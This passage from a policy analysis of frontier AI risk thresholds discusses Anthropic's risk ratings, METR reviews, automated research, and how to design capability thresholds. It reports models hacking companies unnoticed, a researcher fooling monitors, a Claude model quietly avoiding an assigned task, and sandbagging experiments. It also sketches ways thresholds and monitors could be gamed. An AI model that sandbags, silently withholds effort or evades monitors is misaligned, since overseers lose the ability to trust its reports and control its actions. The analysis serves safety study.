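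Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention some simple ones that Anthropic knew about. This is reassuring if the models were trying, but a model that had found those weaknesses and hoped to use them might also have left them out.

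The models' written reasoning is less dependable evidence than Anthropic intended. During training, errors sometimes exposed this reasoning to the system that calculates rewards, which can teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher rewards. Anthropic estimated that these errors affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5.

### Why the rating rose

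Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models "very low" three times, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, its *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview, and the system card for Mythos 5.

| Month | Model | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
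| June | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In June, Anthropic corrected a summary that mistakenly gave Mythos 5's risk as "low" instead of "very low". Two months later, "low" was the official rating. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but no longer trusted them enough to use that rating.

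Some of those disclosures came from Anthropic. Its models had hacked three companies without its knowledge, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs. A model needs little skill at concealment if nobody is checking what it does, and Mowshowitz questions whether a company that missed these incidents would notice subtler misconduct.

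Anthropic did not broadly slow development in response to the new rating. It had no plans to release Model 2, but it described this as normal for an experimental model and continued to use the model heavily for its own work.

METR had questioned the argument about hidden aims months earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it was "Uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial and how that affected its behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It considered the evidence on the model's ability to conceal its goals limited, partly because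 Anthropic had not tried to bring out that ability through further training.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That reassurance isn't available for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitors in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed. That conclusion depends on models having to write down their plans, and it will weaken if later models can do more planning without visible reasoning.

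An error about covert capability would also affect more than one part of Anthropic's case. In April, the company separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed, and it used tests of covert capability in both estimates. If it had put each probability at 1 per cent, the combined risk would have been 1 in 10,000. If both were really 10 per cent because the model was better at concealment than the company thought, the risk would be 1 in 100, a hundred times as high.

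### Automated AI research

Models that help with AI research can work on both safety and capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it was using Mythos Preview widely in research, model training and security, and in work on its deployment safeguards.

Making a model safer and making it more capable both involve proposing a change to training, writing the code and interpreting the results. In CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find the causes of problems the company has already solved. That skill would help whether a faulty training run had made a model slow or dishonest. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 per cent would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff.

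*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline rate of AI progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

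Doubling researchers' output may not double progress, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagree. The gain could be much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's work. As a simplified example, if coding once took 60 per cent of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.4 + 0.6/8, or 0.475 of the original time, so the researcher gets about 2.1 times as much done.

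In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With estimates this close to the threshold, small changes in method could reverse the conclusion.

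On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's progress and the second is about a single model.

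Forecasts let a company act earlier, because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts confidential, so outsiders can't check them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly complains that the public received the conclusion of METR's wider assessment without much of the evidence. That assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

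Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and stronger testing of its safeguards. It also intends to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. These plans don't require it to stop using agents for research. According to Yang (2026), of the Chinese technology site DoNews, the company said in early November it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

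The doubling test measures progress in capabilities, so whether automated research meets it depends on how a company uses that research. If Anthropic assigned all its research agents to alignment, they might do a lot of work without doubling the pace of capabilities progress. The company could still meet the threshold the other way, once a model could replace its researchers.

Automated safety research also depends on agents making a full effort, because an agent that holds back, even for good reasons, can mislead researchers about whether an idea works. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, so that researchers could study the effects. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but silently avoided inventing new ones, and staff noticed only three days later. Mowshowitz sympathises with Claude's reluctance, since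 the request was highly dual-use, but thinks it should have refused openly.

### What the companies restricted and who paid

| Case | Restrictions | Who bore the cost | Priority for protective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Some training and internal work; access to the most advanced cyber abilities | OpenAI, defenders waiting for access, and users whose legitimate work was interrupted | Safety research moved to secure systems first; selected defenders got early access |
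| Anthropic's higher risk rating | No broad slowdown | Little visible cost to users or the company | None tied to the rating |
| Automated research | No halt to research announced by mid-November | Mostly the cost of planned security and monitoring | Anthropic already used models in safety work, but the threshold gave that work no special status |

OpenAI did the most to favour protective uses, but it gave early access to organisations it had already selected. A volunteer who maintains widely used software might have needed Astra's help more but been less likely to get it. OpenAI responded by restricting access and training conditions, while Anthropic mainly planned closer supervision. Neither company tried to make its models worse at understanding code or doing research.

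The companies' incentives also differed. OpenAI could limit the public's use of Astra's cyber abilities and still use the model internally under stricter controls. Anthropic benefits directly from automated research, so restricting it would slow the company's own work. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

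Most of the evidence in all three cases comes from the companies. OpenAI designed and ran the tests that compared Sol with Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US government of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The companies' admissions are more credible than their reassurances, because a company gains little by revealing that its new model is harder to monitor or that its staff missed three break-ins.

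Developers' disclosures can be incomplete even when they admit problems. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Outside reviewers can add a lot when they have access to private material. METR, which had access to the private Risk Report, concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

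## How to write thresholds that do not penalise safety-relevant competence

Outside reviewers can correct a misleading test result, but it is better to give developers less reason to produce one. Thresholds make some test results expensive for developers. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million to delays if a test detected that its model had crossed a threshold, and that a thorough test has a 40 per cent chance of detecting a crossing, compared with 10 per cent for a casual one. The thorough test would then cost the developer an extra $15 million on average (0.3 × $50 million), on top of the testers' pay.

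This incentive is useful for weapons advice, but for a dual-use capability the easy ways to avoid the delays are harmful. A developer that avoids measuring how well its model recognises tests won't know how far to trust the model's other test results. If it trains the skill away, evaluators can no longer use the model to critique their tests. If it trains the model to hide the skill, the risk remains and the model also learns to misreport its own abilities, which makes confessions and similar methods less useful.

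Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described working on Anthropic's policy when crossing a threshold could have forced the company to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted it gone.

Models can respond to the same incentive. In an experiment described in *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions with a note presenting them as a test of dangerous capability. The model underperformed on 43 per cent of the questions. After further training on synthetic documents that taught it that high scores would bring penalties, it underperformed on 96 per cent. As in the earlier sandbagging experiments, the researchers supplied the incentive. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in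 Practice* (2025) warns that ordinary training may also teach models that revealing advanced capabilities leads to penalties. Developers publish their thresholds, so future models may read about them.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that hides a capability to avoid restrictions from holding back effort on safety work, such as security reviews. The second kind is harder to detect because the overseer usually has no list of right answers. If a badly written threshold led a model to sandbag on capability tests, and the model then did the same in security reviews, the threshold would have weakened the work it was meant to protect.

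Part of the remedy is to treat an untested model as over the threshold, so that a developer can't save money by skipping the test. Evaluators can also look for signs that a model is failing on purpose. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists several, including correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and benchmark scores well below the model's performance in real work.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

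Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for a capability that should trigger costly safeguards:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would threaten society.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If the remedy is quick and cheap, developers can simply apply it.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
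4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third criterion leaves room for protective uses. Karnofsky wrote that safeguards should in principle prevent more expected damage than they cost, and he counted delays to beneficial uses against them, much as the break-even model does. He also allowed for society's response. For example, a model that is good at fraud might do less damage than expected if banks use similar models to detect fraud.

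Calibration fails the first criterion, because a model can't cause a catastrophe just by knowing how likely it is to be right. Self-knowledge and theory of mind contribute to some threats, but only when combined with other abilities and an opportunity to act. These three competences therefore shouldn't have their own thresholds. They belong in the tests for a larger harm, such as undetected sabotage.

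Karnofsky sketched two tripwires that relate to persuasion and code understanding. One is a dramatic increase in the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent, and the other is a dramatic acceleration in the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities. He found the potential damage from persuasion hard to quantify, and was less sure of the potential damage from the vulnerabilities than from some other threats.

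### Working back from an acceptable risk

These criteria help a developer choose which capability to set a threshold for, but not the level at which to set it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. Other industries already use such limits. For example, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. A developer would choose the acceptable risk, map the steps from a capability to the harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk exceeds that limit.

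For sabotage by a model, a simple version of the calculation is:

yearly risk = *a* × *e* × *d*

Here *a* is the chance that the model attempts sabotage during the year, *e* is the chance that the attempt escapes notice, and *d* is the chance that an unnoticed attempt causes severe harm. Suppose that the acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000 and *a* is 2 per cent. If the model can change training code, *d* might be 5 per cent, and the highest acceptable value of *e* is:

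0.0001 / (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.1

So the developer should act once the model could escape notice in 10 per cent of attempts. If the model can only read documents, *d* might be 0.01 per cent. The yearly risk would then be at most 1 in 500,000 even if every attempt escaped notice, so a level of evasion skill that is unacceptable in the first job would be tolerable in this one.

All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. If *a* were 10 per cent, the highest acceptable value of *e* in the first job would fall to 2 per cent. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors estimate each step, which makes the total harder to manipulate. For now, they would let risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining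 them. Even a rough calculation is useful, because the developer has to state how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, which can make a threshold too strict.

### Testing the whole task

A threshold on a component skill, such as recognising tests, applies to a model whether it uses the skill to help evaluators or to fool them. A threshold on a complete harmful task is more selective. For sabotage, the task might be altering a training run in a realistic copy of the company's systems without its monitors or staff noticing.

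Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test of this kind that people could in principle run within a year or so. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps. Cheaper tests of component skills can still show when the expensive test is unnecessary, but passing them isn't yet a reason to restrict the model.

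This design also gives developers a better incentive, because they can lower a model's success rate at sabotage by improving their monitors, without making the model worse at anything.

Tests of complete tasks can give false reassurance, however, because one weak step can hide a lot of ability. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds at each of the first four 90 per cent of the time but at the fifth only 5 per cent of the time. It completes the task in about 3 per cent of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.05). If a new tool raises its success rate on the fifth step to 90 per cent, the completion rate rises to 59 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report results for each step separately and repeat the test with help on the weakest one.

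The task that a threshold measures must also be harmful in itself. Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire counts changed votes or actions per dollar, so a model could cross it by giving people accurate information cheaply. A better test of the risk to oversight would be whether a model can persuade a reviewer to approve faulty work.

### Combining ability with access and autonomy

The sabotage calculation suggests a threshold that combines several conditions, similar to Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems. A model crosses it only if it has the relevant ability, enough access to do serious damage, and enough autonomy to act before a person intervenes.

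*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) combines similar factors differently. It considers a system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose, and assigns the highest tier that any one of them indicates. This is a cautious way to decide who may use a system, but if the same rule decided which models to restrict, it would include a highly capable model that cannot act on its own.

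A threshold that requires several conditions together gives developers more ways to argue that a model is exempt. If a dangerous model meets all three conditions of a threshold, but assessors have an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one, they will wrongly exempt it about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Access and autonomy are easier to verify than ability, though, because a company can keep records of permissions and approvals. The company would have to repeat the test whenever those permissions changed.

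The security around a model's weights should depend on the model's ability alone, not on a joint condition of ability and access, because whoever steals the weights decides what access to give the model.

### Pairing harmful uses with protective ones

Evaluators can test both uses of a capability and publish the results together. For code, they could count how many flaws a model repairs and how many it exploits. For theory of mind, they could use the earlier scenario in which a reviewer makes a mistake and the model can correct or exploit it.

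A model's protective score is more useful for deciding what happens after the model crosses a threshold than for deciding whether it has crossed. Karnofsky similarly suggests assessing a model's contribution to both cyber attack and defence before deploying it widely. It would be a mistake to subtract the risk score from the protective score and restrict a model only if the result is negative, because many useful repairs don't make a catastrophic attack acceptable.

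Paired tests could also set a minimum standard. A developer might promise that a new model will admit its own violations at least as often as its predecessor, and that its calibration will be no worse. Training these skills away would then break a commitment instead of helping the developer avoid one. Developers might train specifically for the protective half of the test, but this would make the results misleading only if the model learned the test without becoming more protective. New questions and checks against real use would help detect this.

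### Discounting evidence of good behaviour

Evidence about propensity should count for less if the model may have recognised the tests. Suppose that a model behaves well in all of 100 tests. The simplest cautious approach is to ignore the tests it probably recognised and calculate the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still consistent with the rest, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Highest plausible rate of misbehaviour |
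|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | about 3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 20 | about 14 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 | about 45 per cent |

This assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise typical, which may be false if they are also the least tempting ones.

The discount brings back the original problem, because a developer could shrink it by training the model to conceal that it recognises tests. To prevent this, the rule could apply the bottom row by default. A developer would get a smaller discount only if it measured recognition in ways that don't depend on the model's remarks, and showed that it hadn't trained the model to suppress them. Honest measurement would then usually help the developer. Records of real use don't need this discount, although monitors can miss misbehaviour there too.

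### Early levels that lead only to closer study

A low threshold can be harmless if crossing it only triggers better testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer conducts in-depth tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous ability. The review gave that framework only half marks for explaining why the developer's efforts to bring out a model's abilities would match those of a real attacker, so a second round of tests is not necessarily thorough.

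Some regulators first filter models by the computing power used to train them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this practice but notes that better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing power.

Developers can also use early levels as an excuse to study a model indefinitely. A deadline would help. If the closer tests haven't ruled out the higher level within, say, 60 days, the developer would have to treat the model as having reached it.

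### Changing who may use a skill

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can limit who uses the skill and leave the skill intact, as OpenAI did with Astra. Toh and Jain propose a general version of this approach with three tiers of access. Small, deliberately limited models would be open to anyone. Researchers and businesses would identify themselves to use stronger ones, under controls that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and the operator would record their use and could withdraw access. Independent bodies would set the tiers, and auditors would have separate access to the upper two.

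Developers could base access on what someone protects as well as the size of their organisation, so that volunteer maintainers aren't left out. They would also need to tier the model's own permissions, since limits on users don't restrain a misaligned model.

Persuasion is a harder case. Karnofsky points out that if developers forbid using AI for political persuasion, the main people using it that way may be those willing to break the rules or steal model weights. He suggests that allowing it widely might sometimes be safer, though this could make it easier to turn wealth into political power.

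A threshold can also direct more resources to protective work. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes that developers spend a quarter of their computing power on safety once a model reaches a set score on Epoch AI's index of general capability. ptd admits that the post's estimate of danger at each score is crude, but the spending commitment would give a developer no reason to suppress calibration or self-knowledge in particular.

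### The case for a plain limit

All these refinements give a company more to argue about. A single numerical limit that applies regardless of a model's access, conduct or benefits is easier for outsiders to check, and a company under commercial pressure has fewer ways to justify exceeding it.

The leading example in late 2026 is a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often report it as log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand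 and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the published numbers to calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to reach a limit 0.02 below its current model at the old rate, but about seven weeks at the new one.

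A plain limit on loss also gives developers little reason to make a model hide what it knows about itself, because the limit applies before the later training that shapes how the model answers questions. The limit holds back protective and harmful uses together, which is a drawback, but it doesn't single out the skills needed for oversight.

Even a numerical threshold needs careful definition. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, though the companies would still need to use the same text.

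The measure also doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic problem that no measure of AI capability has a reliable unit. The same fall in loss could bring a small improvement at one point and a large one at another, so nobody can be sure how much danger lies just beyond a limit.

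Developers could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would score badly on normal text, so a developer could stay within the limit with a dangerous model. They still consider a limit on loss harder to manipulate than a promise to write a good safety case. They would support a simple version, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

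Plain limits are therefore most useful as a backstop. They can slow everyone down, or trigger outside scrutiny, when the finer tests become unreliable. They are a poor way to decide which model may do which job, because two models with the same loss can have very different access and tendencies.

### Whether if-then commitments work at all

Better wording won't help if companies abandon a commitment when it becomes hard to keep. This dispute reached a critical point in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, led the rewrite and published a personal defence of it.

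Karnofsky argued that the old policy had attached unrealistic consequences to its next thresholds. It implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves. He thought this was impossible in the time available without something close to a pause, possibly for years, so the goal didn't motivate people. Stopping users from getting help with weapons had been ambitious but achievable, and busy teams across the company had cooperated on it because of the policy.

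Karnofsky also described a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high. By his account, Anthropic had been in this zone over weapons advice for more than nine months. He expected a company that paused alone in this zone to look alarmist while its competitors continued.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the old policy was binding. He considered the change a broken promise and concluded that "If-then commitments are dead." He thought nobody had developed tests clear enough to trigger them, and that the effort would have been better spent on measures that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for AI companies or a halt to building data centres. Karnofsky answered that political support for an immediate slowdown had been even weaker, and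 that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies behave.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new policy and ended with a more favourable one. They agreed that the old policy had rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that it had crossed a threshold. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep, and they valued its new risk reports, which also cover some internal models. But they thought that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself, and that dropping the promise to pause made it more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

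Habryka is right that a voluntary promise to pause is weak, and Karnofsky largely concedes this, but "dead" is too strong. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic, and note that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. OpenAI's early disclosure about Astra also suggests that thresholds can matter, although the Hugging Face break-in had already given the company a reason to be cautious.

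The dispute suggests that crossing a threshold for a dual-use capability should have consequences serious enough to change what a company does, but not so severe that the company can't bear them and is encouraged to deny the finding. Removing a model's access to training code meets both conditions, as does adding monitors before restoring access. A developer can do either within days and keep using the model elsewhere.

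By November, the debate had turned to rules for the whole industry. Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In October, the White House and several leading companies had released a voluntary Joint Commitment. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but thought it left important questions open. Common rules would weaken Karnofsky's argument against pausing unilaterally, because competitors would face the same limits.

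Outsiders would still need to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. These evaluators could check a joint condition directly because they could see which permissions a model actually has.

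### A worked example for situational awareness

Suppose a developer is considering three versions of a commitment on situational awareness. Under each, a model that crosses the threshold must stop its current job until the developer adds safeguards.

- Single skill: the model recognises at least 85 per cent of tests when asked.
- Complete task: the model sabotages a simulated training run without being noticed in at least 10 per cent of attempts, the level from the earlier risk calculation.
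- Joint condition: the model meets the complete-task condition, can change real training, testing or monitoring systems, and can work for more than an hour without a person's approval.

The developer has two hypothetical models. Model X reads draft tests and points out details that reveal they are tests. Model Y repairs training code overnight.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises tests | 92 per cent | 70 per cent |
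| Completes the sabotage task | 15 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Access | Reads draft tests; cannot change any system | Can change training code |
| Autonomy | A person reads every answer | Works for eight hours without approval |
| Single-skill version | Stopped | Allowed |
| Complete-task version | Stopped | Stopped |
| Joint version | Allowed | Stopped |

The single-skill version wrongly stops Model X, which is helping evaluators improve their tests, and leaves Model Y free to change training code overnight. The complete-task version stops both models, although Model X has no access to the training runs it is able to sabotage. Only the joint version stops Model Y alone. If the developer later gave Model X the same access and autonomy as Model Y, Model X would cross the joint threshold too.

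The other two conditions are still useful if they trigger different responses. The full commitment could read:

1. If a model recognises at least 85 per cent of tests, evaluators will discount its good behaviour in them and look for the giveaways. The model faces no restriction for this alone.
2. If a model completes the sabotage task in at least 10 per cent of attempts, the developer will strengthen the security around its weights.
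3. If that model also meets the access and autonomy conditions, the developer will suspend its access within 24 hours. It may restore the access once outside testers find that new safeguards have brought the success rate below 10 per cent.
4. An untested model counts as having reached all three levels.

A developer could get around the single-skill version by training the model to answer "no" when asked about tests, or by choosing a convenient question, since the wording strongly affected GPT-5.4's answers. The developer would gain less from doing this under the full commitment, because a high score leads only to a discount and closer study.

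Under the complete-task version, a developer could get a model cleared by repeating the test and reporting only the lowest score. If Model Y's true success rate is 12 per cent, it has about a 23 per cent chance of scoring below 10 per cent in 100 attempts, and roughly a 70 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five such tests. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and publishing every result would prevent this selective reporting. With 500 attempts in a single test, the chance of a misleading pass falls to about 7 per cent. The developer could also use a stronger monitor in the test than in real work, so outside testers should check that the monitors match.

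A developer could get around the joint version by having one copy of Model Y write the changes and another program install them, so that neither appears to meet all the conditions. The developer could also have an employee approve the work every 59 minutes without reading it. The rule should therefore count the combined access of systems that pass work to each other, and count an approval only if the person has reviewed the changes. Outside testers could check the reviews by planting obvious faults and counting how many the reviewers reject.

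A model might also fail the sabotage task on purpose, which would defeat both the complete-task and joint versions. Evaluators could compare its results with those on equally difficult programming jobs unrelated to sabotage. If Model Y succeeded at 60 per cent of those jobs but only 5 per cent of the corresponding steps in the sabotage test, the developer should use the higher figure for those steps until it can explain the difference.
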